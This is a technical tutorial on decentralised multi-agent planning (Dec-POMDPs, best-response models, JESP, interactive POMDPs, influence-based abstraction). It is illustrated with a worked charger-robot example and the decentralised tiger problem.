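The two kinds of policy tie only because each robot starts Low with probability 1/2. Letting both robots try is better when Low batteries are rarer, because collisions are then rarer too, and reserving the slot for one robot is better when Low batteries are more common. When each robot starts Low with probability 3/4, for instance, reserving the slot earns 6.25 and letting both try earns 5.875.

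### Adding communication

If every agent broadcasts its observation at each step, without penalty, delay or error, all the agents have the same record of joint observations. They also know the joint actions, because they know the joint policy. Each agent can therefore compute the same belief over states, using the single-agent formula with joint actions and joint observations, and look up its part of the best joint action for that belief. The team is then equivalent to a single agent in a POMDP, and researchers call this model a multiagent POMDP. In the charger example, the pooled observations reveal the state, so the result is the earlier joint MDP.

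The robots need much less than this. If robot 1 tells robot 2 whether it is Low, robot 1 can charge whenever it is Low, and robot 2 can charge when it is Low and robot 1 is not. One message in one direction is enough to reach 7.75. If each message reduces the reward by $c$ and robot 1 always sends one, communicating is worthwhile only when $c$ is below 0.25. Robot 1 can instead send a message only when it is Low, because robot 2 can then take silence to mean High. Robot 1 then sends a message half the time, so communicating is worthwhile as long as $c$ is below 0.5.

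An ordinary Dec-POMDP can include messages like these. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent has an action that marks a blackboard and another can observe the mark. The mark has no built-in meaning, so the planner has to work out what the agents should use it for when computing the joint policy.

### Neighbouring models

The multi-agent models in this report differ in what each agent can act on, whether the agents' observations together reveal the state, and whose reward counts.

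| Model | What an agent's action may depend on | Do all observations together reveal the state? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint MDP | the state | yes, and so does each agent's own | shared |
| Multiagent POMDP | all agents' actions and observations | not in general | shared |
| Dec-MDP | its own local history | yes | shared |
| Dec-POMDP | its own local history | not in general | shared |
| Partially observable stochastic game | its own local history | not in general | one per agent |

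A multiagent POMDP and a Dec-POMDP can have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different policies and histories. Oliehoek and Amato call the traditional definition of a Dec-POMDP underspecified because its list of components does not include what the agents can tell each other. They fix this by describing the environment and the agents separately. For a Dec-POMDP, the description of the agents states that no agent receives any information beyond its own observations.

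The name "Dec-MDP" is a little misleading because it suggests that the agents can see the state. They could see it only if they combined their observations, which they cannot do while acting. In the charger example, which is a Dec-MDP, each robot knows its own battery perfectly and there is no noise, but the team still loses 0.25. In the worst case, Dec-MDPs are as hard to solve as Dec-POMDPs.

### When each robot has its own reward

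Suppose the two robots again have different owners, which makes the problem a partially observable stochastic game. Robot 1 is Low, and robot 2 tries whenever it is Low.

If robot 1 tries, there is an even chance that robot 2 is High and the slot is free, in which case robot 1 gets a total of 3 over both steps. Otherwise the two compete, and robot 1's expected total is 2. Trying therefore gives robot 1 an average of 2.5, whereas working gives it $1 + 1 = 2$, so robot 1 should try if only its own reward counts.

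The team's total averages 6 whether robot 1 tries or works. If robot 1 tries, the total is 8 when robot 2 is High and 4 when robot 2 is Low. If robot 1 works, the totals are 7 and 5. By trying, robot 1 gains 0.5, and robot 2 loses the same amount on average because of the collisions.

A Low robot also does better by trying if the other robot never tries, since it is then sure to get the slot and a total of 3. The only equilibrium is therefore for both robots to try when they are Low. Reserving the slot for robot 1 is just as good for the team, but it is not an equilibrium, because robot 2 can expect 3.5 if it keeps to the arrangement and 3.75 if it breaks it.

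Selfishness doesn't lower the team's total here, but only because of the tie. When each robot starts Low with probability 3/4, selfish robots still both try and earn 5.875 between them, although 6.25 is possible. The robots' separate goals cause this loss of 0.375, which is in addition to what they lose by not seeing each other's batteries.

### The decentralised tiger problem

Much of the research on Dec-POMDPs uses a test problem that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and the two arrangements are equally likely. At every step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other agent.

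Each agent that listens reduces the team's reward by 1. The team gains 20 if both agents open the treasure door and loses 50 if both open the tiger's door. It loses 100 if they open different doors. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gains 9 for the treasure or loses 101 for the tiger.

When either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again and both agents hear an uninformative noise. An agent that didn't open a door can't tell that this has happened. The problem is not a Dec-MDP, because the agents' pooled observations still leave some doubt about where the tiger is.

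With three steps, the best joint policy is for both agents to listen twice. If an agent heard the tiger on the same side both times, it then opens the other door. Otherwise it listens again. Each agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.7225 and two wrong ones with probability 0.0225, which gives the following outcomes for the last step.

| Last step | Probability | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
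| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.3685 | 9 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 |

The average is 9.19. The first two steps subtract 4 in total, which leaves 5.19. This agrees with the optimal value of 5.1908 that Oliehoek and colleagues computed, and *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) also gives 5.19.

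If the agents pooled what they heard, they would still listen twice. Both would then open the door that most of their four observations favoured, or listen again after a tie. They would find the treasure together with probability 0.89 instead of 0.52, and the value would rise to 13.02, even though the agents make the same four observations in both cases.

With four steps, the optimal value for separate agents is lower, at 4.80, because the agents cannot wait out the extra step without losing reward. Their best policy is to listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. The third round of listening reduces the reward by 2 but improves the expected result of the last step by only 1.61.

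Al-Husseini and colleagues computed values for longer horizons. Over nine steps, separate agents can earn at most 15.57, exactly three times the three-step value, so they can do no better than play the three-step policy three times, forgetting everything between runs. If they pooled their observations, they could earn 53.47.

The gap is smaller in another test problem, where two agents fight fires in a row of three houses and each gets only an unreliable indication of whether the house it visits is on fire. Over five steps, the optimal value is −7.07 for separate agents and −6.98 for agents who share everything.

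## How one agent reasons about the hidden states of the others

Each agent in a Dec-POMDP acts only on its own local history, so its policy does not take the other agents' hidden states as input. But an agent that knows the others' policies can compute from its local history how likely each of their hidden states is, and use this belief to choose the best action. Once an agent has a finished policy, it no longer needs the belief, because it can look up the action for its history.

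### The best-response model

Agent $i$'s best response is its best policy when the policies of all other agents, written $\pi_{-i}$, are fixed. Likewise, $a_{-i}$, $o_{-i}$ and $h_{-i}$ stand for the other agents' actions, observations and local histories. Oliehoek and colleagues find the best response by building a POMDP in which agent $i$ is the only decision maker. The other agents may follow any rule that maps their local histories to action probabilities, even a learning algorithm that changes its behaviour over time.

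With their policies fixed, the others no longer decide anything. Their actions are chance events, like a battery running down, except that the probabilities depend on local histories that agent $i$ cannot see. So we add those histories to the hidden state, which becomes the pair $(s, h_{-i})$. Three things then happen to this pair in one step:

- The other agents act, choosing $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})$. This is the product of the individual agents' probabilities, since each acts on its own history.
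- The world moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, where $a$ combines $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$.
- The other agents observe $o_{-i}$. The probability of this is $\sum_{o_i} O(o \mid a, s')$, summed over everything agent $i$ might observe at the same time.

Each of the other agents adds its action and observation to its history, which gives $h_{-i}'$. The transition probability of the new model is the product of the three terms:

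$$\bar P(s', h_{-i}' \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{o_i} O(o \mid a, s').$$

Agent $i$ then receives its own observation with probability

$$\bar O(o_i \mid a_i, s', h_{-i}') = \frac{O(o \mid a, s')}{\sum_{\tilde o_i} O(\tilde o_i, o_{-i} \mid a, s')}.$$

The denominator matters when the agents' observations depend on each other, as the robots' messages about the charging slot do.

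This is an ordinary POMDP. The probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and agent $i$'s action, and the probability of its observation depends only on that action and the new pair. The reward depends only on the current pair, agent $i$'s action and the new pair, since the new histories record what the others did. Agent $i$ can therefore keep a belief $b_i(s, h_{-i})$, update it with the usual formula and solve the usual Bellman equation. All histories are empty at the start, so its first belief is $b_0$.

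This approach can require too many states. An agent with $|A_j|$ actions and $|\Omega_j|$ observations can have up to $(|A_j||\Omega_j|)^{t-1}$ different histories by step $t$, and the numbers for different agents multiply. Oliehoek and colleagues compare this to two people carrying a table, each having to reason about the inner workings of the other's brain and every image the other has seen. They call the approach infeasible in general and replace the histories with a summary of the other agents' influence on agent $i$'s local problem.

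### What a robot can infer about the other battery

Suppose the charger example has two robots, and robot 2 tries for the slot exactly when it is Low. Before the first step, robot 1 believes that robot 2 is Low with probability 1/2. After that step, robot 1's belief should depend on what it did and whether it got the slot.

| Robot 1 at the first step | Probability that robot 2 is Low at the second step |
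|---|---|
| works | 1/4 |
| tries and gets the slot | 2/3 |
| tries and misses | 0 |

If robot 1 works, it learns nothing about robot 2, but it can still predict robot 2's current state. If robot 2 was Low, it had the slot to itself and is now High. If robot 2 was High, it worked and is now Low with probability 1/2. The probability that robot 2 is now Low is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, whether robot 1 was High or Low.

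If robot 1 tries for the slot and misses, robot 2 must have taken it. Robot 1 can then be certain that robot 2's battery is High, even though it has never seen that battery.

If robot 1 gets the slot, robot 2 is more likely to be Low. Either robot 2 was High and worked, which has probability 1/2, or it was Low and lost the draw, which has probability 1/4. Robot 1 therefore gets the slot with probability 3/4. In the first case robot 2 is now Low half the time, and in the second it is still Low, so each case contributes 1/4 to the probability that robot 1 gets the slot and robot 2 ends up Low. Given that robot 1 got the slot, the probability that robot 2 is Low is (1/4 + 1/4) / (3/4) = 2/3.

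More generally, if robot 1 believes that robot 2 is Low with probability $b$, its next belief is $\tfrac12(1-b)$ after working, $1/(2-b)$ after getting the slot, and 0 after a miss. If robot 1 starts with a belief of 1/2 and keeps working, its belief moves to 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, converging to 1/3.

The accuracy of these beliefs depends on the assumption about robot 2's policy. If robot 2 never tried for the slot, a Low robot 2 would stay Low, and robot 1's belief after a step of working would be 3/4 instead of 1/4.

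### Why the batteries alone are not enough

In the calculation above, robot 1 only had to keep track of robot 2's battery, because robot 2's action depended on nothing else. Now suppose robot 2 still tries when it is Low, but after a miss it works for one step before trying again.

Suppose robot 1 got the slot at the first step. It still believes that robot 2 is Low with probability 2/3, but half of that probability covers the case where robot 2 has just missed and will now work. So robot 1 should expect robot 2 to try with probability only 1/3. If robot 1 instead knew that two thirds of robots start out Low, then before the first step it would have the same belief about the battery but should expect robot 2 to try with probability 2/3. Robot 1's belief about the battery is therefore not enough to predict what robot 2 will do, and robot 1 must also keep track of robot 2's history.

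Nair, Tambe and colleagues pointed out in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* that in Dec-POMDPs generally, an agent faces a "complex but normal single-agent POMDP" when the other agents' policies are fixed. But its belief has to cover the others' observation histories as well as the state of the world.

Often an agent needs only part of those histories. The polite robot's behaviour depends on which of three situations it is in: High, Low, or Low after a miss. A finite-state controller represents a policy as a fixed set of such situations, called nodes, with an action for each node and a rule for moving between nodes after each observation. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) puts the other agents' current nodes into the hidden state in place of their histories. The polite robot then has three possible nodes at every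 step, whereas the number of its possible histories nearly doubles with each step.

Using nodes instead of histories can cause a small technical problem. A history contains all of an agent's past actions and observations, but a node may not show which observation led to it, and agent $i$'s own observation may depend on that missing information. It may then be impossible to split the model into a transition formula and an observation formula. Yang You and colleagues restore the split by adding agent $i$'s latest observation to the state.

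### When every policy depends on the others

Computing an agent's best response requires the other agents' policies, but those policies should themselves be best responses. Nair and colleagues handle this circularity with an algorithm called Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). It starts from an arbitrary joint policy and replaces one agent's policy with a best response while holding the others fixed. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent can improve the team's expected reward by changing its policy alone.

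The process must stop, because every replacement raises the value of the joint policy and there are only finitely many deterministic joint policies over a finite horizon. When it stops, each agent's policy is a best response to all the others, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game where all agents share the same reward. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, call such a joint policy person-by-person optimal. The best joint policy always has this property, but worse ones can too.

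Sinha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of one step, in which both agents receive the reward shown.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −10 | 6 |

Both agents should choose B. But if both currently choose A, JESP stops there, because either agent switching alone would lower the reward from 2 to −10. The result therefore depends on the starting policy. Suppose agent 2 starts by choosing A with probability 0.9 and agent 1 responds first. Agent 1 expects $0.9 \cdot 2 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = 0.8$ from A and $-0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 6 = -8.4$ from B, so it chooses A, and then agent 2 does too. Agent 1 chooses B only if agent 2's initial probability of A is below 4/7.

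The charger example with two robots and two steps has no such trap. A High robot does best by working, whatever the other robot does. If neither robot ever tries, either one can raise the total from 7 to 7.5 by trying when it is Low. So the process always ends at 7.5, the best possible total.

On the decentralised tiger problem, JESP sometimes finds the best joint policy and sometimes stops at a worse one. With the usual rewards, Nair and colleagues found that it reached the best joint policy for two and three steps from each of three random starts. They then removed the penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. With two steps, the best plan is to open that door together both times, for an expected reward of 20. But "always listen", with an expected reward of −4, is also person-by-person optimal, because opening a door alone is too risky. Some runs of JESP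 stopped at a suboptimal policy. Nair and colleagues' remedy is to restart from other random policies and keep the best result.

JESP has the advantage of searching one agent's policies at a time. For three steps of the tiger problem, each agent has 2,187 deterministic policies that depend only on its observations, so there are about 4.8 million joint policies. Even with JESP, Nair and colleagues needed 318 seconds when they checked each agent's policies one by one. When they instead solved the best-response POMDP by backward induction, the time was too short to measure. This method took 1.4 seconds for six steps and 30 for seven, because the number of histories grows with each step.

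Sinha and colleagues try to avoid poor stopping points instead of relying only on restarts. Their algorithm first replaces the expected reward $E[X]$ with $\tfrac{1}{\lambda} \log E[e^{\lambda X}]$, which gives extra weight to high rewards, and then gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero. In the table above, with $\lambda = 1$ and agent 2 choosing A nine times out of ten, A is worth about 1.9 to agent 1 and B about 3.7, so agent 1 chooses the riskier B, and agent 2 then switches to B. The algorithm also moves each policy only part of the way towards the best response, so that agents do not rule out actions too early.

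Sinha and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 steps of the tiger problem, using agents with only two memory states. The full algorithm earned 120.3. Without the partial moves it earned −200, the same as two agents that listen at every step. Methods that let agents use longer histories reach about 170.9, so the small memory may explain some of the remaining gap. With four memory states, Sinha and colleagues' agents earned 152.0.

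If the agents have different rewards, updating their policies one at a time may never end. For example, if one of two agents wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to switch.

### When the other agents' policies are unknown

So far we have assumed that agent $i$ knows exactly how the others respond to their histories. This is reasonable when one planner writes the policies for the whole team, but not when a robot meets another company's robot at the charger.

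A modest extension is to assume that the others' policies come from a known list, with a known probability for each. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) describes a planning agent that keeps a joint belief over the state of the world, the others' histories and their policies. Suppose robot 1 thinks it equally likely that robot 2 tries for the slot whenever it is Low and that it never tries. If robot 1 tries and misses, it knows that robot 2 has the policy of trying. If robot 1 gets the slot, the probability that robot 2 has that policy falls from 1/2 to 3/7. If robot 1 works instead of trying, it learns nothing about robot 2's policy, so it may be worth trying partly to learn which policy robot 2 has.

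The space of such beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents. Schwartz and colleagues therefore represent a belief with a sample of possible situations and search ahead by simulation. They applied the method to problems with up to four agents and about $10^{14}$ states. It still needs the list of policies in advance.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents the interactive POMDP, in which agent $i$ predicts what agent $j$ will do by working out what would be rational for $j$, given $j$'s preferences and beliefs. The hidden state combines the state of the world with a model of agent $j$. A simple model may just give fixed probabilities for $j$'s actions. An intentional model contains $j$'s belief, its reward function and everything else needed to compute its best action.

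The framework takes one agent's point of view. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) presents it as complementary to the Dec-POMDP, in which a planner usually works out policies for the whole team. In this framework, the agents may have conflicting rewards, and agent $i$ need not assume that all agents are playing the same equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see avoiding this assumption as an advantage, because there may be several equilibria, and an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it expects others to depart from it.

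Suppose that agent $i$ knows everything about $j$ except its belief $b_j$. After acting and observing $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its own belief as follows:

$$b_i'(s', b_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, b_j} b_i(s, b_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid b_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid a, s') \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid a, s')\, \mathbf{1}[b_j \to b_j'].$$

To get $\Pr(a_j \mid b_j)$, agent $i$ solves $j$'s decision problem and splits the probability equally between $j$'s best actions. The last factor is 1 if $j$, starting from $b_j$, would arrive at $b_j'$ after doing $a_j$ and observing $o_j$, and 0 otherwise. So agent $i$ runs $j$'s belief update inside its own, once for each observation $j$ might have made. The formula assumes that agents cannot see each other's beliefs and can influence them only by changing something the other agent can observe.

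Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through this reasoning in a version of the tiger problem where each agent has its own reward and can usually hear a creak when the other opens a door. At the start, neither agent has any information about where the tiger is, and agent $i$ knows that $j$ has none. Agent $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen, and listens too. It hears a growl on the left and no creak. Its belief is now as follows.

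| Tiger | Probability that $j$ gives to "left" | Probability that $i$ gives to this case |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.1275 |

Agent $i$ is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5 per cent sure that $j$ also thinks the left is more likely.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared such modelling with an ordinary POMDP that treats $j$ as noise, with a 0.1 probability of opening each door at every step. The two do equally well with one step left. With two steps left, agent $i$ gains from knowing that $j$ will behave differently when less time remains. With three, it also gains from tracking what $j$ has probably heard. After one growl on the left and no creak, agent $i$ predicts that $j$ will listen again with probability 0.966, compared with 0.8 under the noise model.

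### Beliefs about beliefs

In the tiger example, agent $j$ treats agent $i$ as noise. If $j$ also reasons about $i$, then $i$ needs a belief about what $j$ believes about $i$, and so on without end. Jin, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this regress as a problem for multi-agent planning and add that modelling the levels of belief explicitly scales poorly with the number of agents and the size of the belief space. The best-response model avoids the regress because a fixed policy already gives the other agent's action for every history, so agent $i$ doesn't need to model the reasoning behind that action.

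Infinitely nested beliefs can't be computed exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the nesting off at a finite level. A level-0 agent treats the others as noise and solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. This makes every calculation finite, but an agent may misjudge agents that reason at its own level or above.

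The charger example shows that this can lower the team's expected reward. Suppose two robots on the same team each start Low with probability 3/4 and have two steps. A level-0 robot assumes that the slot is always free, so it tries when it is Low. A level-1 robot expects its partner to do that, so when it is Low it works and leaves the slot to the partner. The team's expected reward is then 5.5, against 5 if the level-1 robot tried as well. A level-2 robot expects its partner to leave the slot free, so it tries.

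| Levels of the two robots | What they do when Low | Team's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both try | 5.875 |
| 1 and 1 | neither tries | 5.5 |
| 2 and 2 | both try | 5.875 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | one tries | 6.25 |

Two identical robots do worse at level 1 than at level 0, and at level 2 they only return to their level 0 result. The robots do well when their levels differ by one, because then the higher-level robot is right about its partner. A team that can plan beforehand can achieve the same 6.25 without nested beliefs by reserving the slot for one robot.

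Deeper nesting also takes more computation. If an agent considers up to $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *NestRL* (2026), a training method for AI systems that work with people, keeps the levels but replaces exact belief updates with a learned summary of the interaction so far. It trains each level's policy against fixed policies from the level below. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also avoids this exponential growth by representing all agents' beliefs together as one point in a low-dimensional space, but it models only first-order beliefs.

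Unlimited mutual modelling may also be inconsistent. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, which is whether every player can hold beliefs that give nonzero probability to the strategies the others will actually use, when those strategies are themselves optimal given such beliefs. A computable agent that tries to predict an equally capable agent, which is in turn predicting it, runs into self-reference. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

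*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that, in a certain class of environments, Bayesian agents with access to a reflective oracle can assign positive probability to worlds containing other Bayesian agents as powerful as themselves. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to infinite games. The regress of agents modelling one another therefore doesn't prove that such agents are impossible, although a robot could not run an oracle of this kind.

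A team can also avoid nested beliefs by agreeing on more in advance. Jin and colleagues describe a method in which all agents know a common rule that maps an agent's private information and a public belief to its action. The public belief uses only what all agents can see, so each agent can compute it and knows that the others have the same one. This works well when actions are visible, as in many card games, because each action reveals something about the private information behind it. Robots that cannot see each other's batteries, actions or charging results have no public observations, so they can update the public belief only by predicting from the common rule and the time that has passed.

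## Why the chance of getting a resource depends on agents one cannot see

A robot deciding whether to try for the charging slot needs to know its resource probability, which is its chance of getting the slot if it tries. The robot can compute this probability from a belief about the other robots' batteries and histories, but the probability is not a fixed property of the charger the way a drain rate is a fixed property of a battery.

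### Deriving the resource probability

Suppose agent $i$ has local history $h_i$ and tries for the resource. If the state is $s$ and the other agents do $a_{-i}$, the rules of the world give agent $i$ the resource with some probability $g(s, a_{-i})$. In the charger example this is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other robots that try. Agent $i$ sees neither $s$ nor $a_{-i}$, so it has to average over both:

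$$\rho_i(h_i) = \sum_{s,\,h_{-i}} b_i(s, h_{-i}) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; g(s, a_{-i}).$$

The outer sum runs over everything hidden from the agent, weighted by its belief, and the inner sum runs over the other agents' possible actions in each case, weighted by their policies. Oliehoek and colleagues use the same double sum to predict a best-responding agent's next observation. The resource probability is a special case of that prediction, because the message about the slot is one of the robot's observations.

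For two robots at the first step, if robot 2 tries exactly when it is Low, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, as before.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the random draw between competing robots, but some would remain without it. Suppose robot 1 always wins a contested slot and tries exactly when it is Low. The allocation is then no longer random, but robot 2 still gets the slot only half the time it tries, because it cannot see whether robot 1 is Low. A controller that saw both batteries could predict the result with certainty.

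For $n$ robots that each try with probability $q$, independently, there is a shortcut. Some robot gets the slot unless nobody tries, so this happens with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, and by symmetry each robot has a $1/n$ share of it. A robot gets the slot only if it tries, so dividing by $q$ gives its chance when it does:

$$\rho = \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}.$$

With $q = 1/2$ this is 0.75 for two robots, 0.39 for five and 0.20 for ten. Using only the average number of rivals, which is 4.5 for ten robots, gives $1/5.5 = 0.18$. This is too low because a step with two fewer rivals than average raises the chance by more than a step with two more lowers it.

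A robot that is Low, has two steps left and cares only about its own reward earns 2 by working at both steps. If it tries for the slot instead, it earns 3 if it gets the slot and 1 if it misses. Trying therefore earns $1 + 2\rho$ on average, where $\rho$ is its chance of getting the slot. The robot should try only if $\rho$ is above 1/2, which is the case with one such rival but not with nine.

### The same battery with different histories

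Go back to two robots, with robot 2 trying whenever it is Low. Robot 1 is Low in every row of this table.

| Robot 1's situation | Probability that robot 2 is Low | Resource probability |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Second step, after working while High | 1/4 | 0.875 |
| Second step, after trying and missing | 0 | 1 |

Robot 1's battery level is therefore not a Markov state, since knowing how the robot came to be Low changes the probabilities of what happens next. A two-state MDP for robot 1 with a single chance of charging is wrong whatever value the modeller chooses. Adding the step number to the state would separate the first row from the others, but not the second from the third. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, note that the Markov property is lost whenever a modeller drops outside variables that affect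 the local ones.

### No number without policies

Robot 1's chance of getting the resource is 1/2 if robot 2 always tries for it and 1 if robot 2 never does. Better sensors would not be enough to determine this chance, because even if robot 1 could see that robot 2's battery was Low, it would still need to know what robot 2 does in that state. A joint MDP avoids this problem by specifying a separate probability for every joint action, and none for robot 1's action alone.

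Anything computed from the resource probability, such as the value of trying to get the resource, also depends on the unseen agents. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that an agent's local action values are valid only while the others keep their current policies, so the agent can learn only the values those policies produce. If the others are learning too, its values go out of date.

### Rivals that move together

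Suppose robot 1 has nine rivals and each of them tries half the time. If they do so independently, robot 1's chance is 0.20. But suppose the nine come off the same shift, so that a single coin flip decides whether they are all Low and all try, or all High and all work. Robot 1's chance is then

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10} = 0.55.$$

Recording how often each of the nine rivals tries would not distinguish the two cases, but the best action differs between them. With two steps left, a Low robot maximising its own reward earns 2 by working. Trying has an expected reward of 1.4 if the rivals act independently, so working is better, but 2.1 if they move together, so trying is better.

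These individual frequencies are compatible with any chance from 0.183 to 0.55, provided the rivals' behaviour is independent of robot 1's own battery. The chance is lowest when either four or five rivals try at every step, so the queue is never empty.

If robot 1 comes off the same shift as the others, its own battery level is evidence about theirs. When its battery is Low, all the others are Low too, and its chance of getting the resource is only 0.10.

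### Can the robot just count?

Instead of modelling the other robots, robot 1 could record how often it gets the slot when it tries. This is a sensible method when the other robots' policies are fixed and robot 1 keeps separate counts for histories that reveal different information. The counts reflect the effects of hidden batteries, the random draw and any correlation among the other robots.

With one pooled count, however, the result depends on robot 1's own behaviour. Suppose the two robots run indefinitely, and robot 2 always tries when it is Low and works when it is High.

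| Robot 1's behaviour | Long-run share of its tries that succeed |
|---|---|
| Tries at every step | 0.750 |
| Tries only when Low | 0.875 |
| Tries very rarely, at random times | 0.833 |

Robot 2 is Low half the time if robot 1 tries at every step, because robot 1 often keeps it from charging, but only a third of the time if robot 1 hardly ever tries. The chance is highest in the middle row because a Low battery means that robot 1 did not get the slot at the previous step, so robot 2 got it if it tried. Robot 2 is then Low only if it was High and has just drained, which happens in a quarter of robot 1's tries.

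So a robot that explores by trying at every step will measure 0.75. If it then tries only when it is Low, that estimate becomes wrong, even though robot 2 has not changed its policy.

Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, analyse this problem for neural networks that predict what outside agents will do. A network trained on data from one policy may learn correlations that disappear when the agent changes its policy. Suau and colleagues prove that predictions stay valid after such a change if the network's inputs include enough local history to make the rest irrelevant, and if the agent's policies use only its own actions and observations. The complete local history is always enough, but in practice a small network trained on all of it may still learn unreliable correlations. They therefore recommend giving the network only the smallest sufficient part.

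They also consider how much memory such a predictor needs. If the agent remembers only the last $k$ steps, a predictor that uses the same $k$ steps is enough, provided the agent's older actions would add nothing to the prediction. They tested this in a simulated warehouse where items disappear after exactly eight steps. Agents without memory did equally well whether or not the predictor had memory, while agents with memory needed a predictor that used the history. An agent that forgets may still do much worse than one that doesn't.

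Counting also fails if the other robots react to the same numbers. Suppose ten robots have different owners, and every morning all ten are Low, know this, and have two steps left. Each tries for the slot if the chance of getting it was above 1/2 the day before. If nobody tries one day, a robot that tried would have been certain to succeed, so all ten try the next day and the chance is 0.10. The day after that, nobody tries. The estimate is out of date every day, however carefully the robots measure it. If they all behave alike, the only steady arrangement is for each to try with probability about 0.17, which makes the chance 1/2 and leaves every robot indifferent between trying and working.

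A rival that learns still formally satisfies the assumption of fixed policies, because a policy can itself be a learning algorithm. The frequencies at each step are then stable across many restarts of the whole run, but they may change over the course of a single run, and a real robot usually gets only one run.

### Influence-based abstraction

Robot 1 needs to remember some of the past, and Oliehoek and colleagues worked out exactly which parts it can ignore. Their method, influence-based abstraction, takes the other agents' policies as fixed and builds a smaller model for one agent.

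The modeller first divides the variables that describe the world into modelled factors $x_i$ and non-modelled factors $y_i$. The modelled factors must include anything that directly affects agent $i$'s observations or reward, even if the agent cannot see it. For example, a robot with a broken battery gauge must still model its battery because the battery affects its reward.

Some modelled factors depend only on other modelled factors and the agent's own actions. Others also depend directly on variables outside the local model, which are either non-modelled factors or other agents' actions. These outside variables are called influence sources, written $u$, and anything further away can affect the agent only through them. Suau and colleagues give the example of a controller for one set of traffic lights in a large city. Traffic elsewhere in the city may eventually affect the intersection, but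 only through the roads that lead into it, so the controller needs to predict only the cars arriving on those roads.

The modeller next works out what the agent needs to remember. This is a set $D$ of past local variables such that, once the agent knows $D$, the rest of its history gives no further information about the influence sources or the histories that determine them. Such a set is called a d-separating set, and standard algorithms can find a smallest one from a graph of which variables affect which.

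The influence is then the probability distribution of the sources given $D$. Let $y_u$ be the sources that are state variables, $a_u$ the sources that are actions, and $h_u$ the histories of the agents who choose those actions. Then

$$I(u \mid D) = \sum_{h_u} \pi_u(a_u \mid h_u)\, \Pr(y_u, h_u \mid D).$$

The other agents' histories appear inside this sum and nowhere else. Once somebody has computed the influence, the agent can forget about them. Its local model has states $(x_i, D)$ and transition probabilities

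$$\Pr(x_i' \mid x_i, D, a_i) = \sum_u \Pr(x_i' \mid x_i, a_i, u)\, I(u \mid D).$$

After each step the agent must be able to update $D$ from the old $D$, its action and the change in its local state. The result is an ordinary POMDP, or an MDP if the agent sees all its modelled factors, and any standard method can solve it.

The sum runs over all the sources together, which preserves their correlations. Suppose the robots that compete for the slot also block the corridor leading to it. Multiplying the separate chances of a clear corridor and a free slot would then give the wrong answer, because both depend on the same robots. Oliehoek and colleagues show that multiplying is safe if the two effects have different sources and those sources are independent given $D$.

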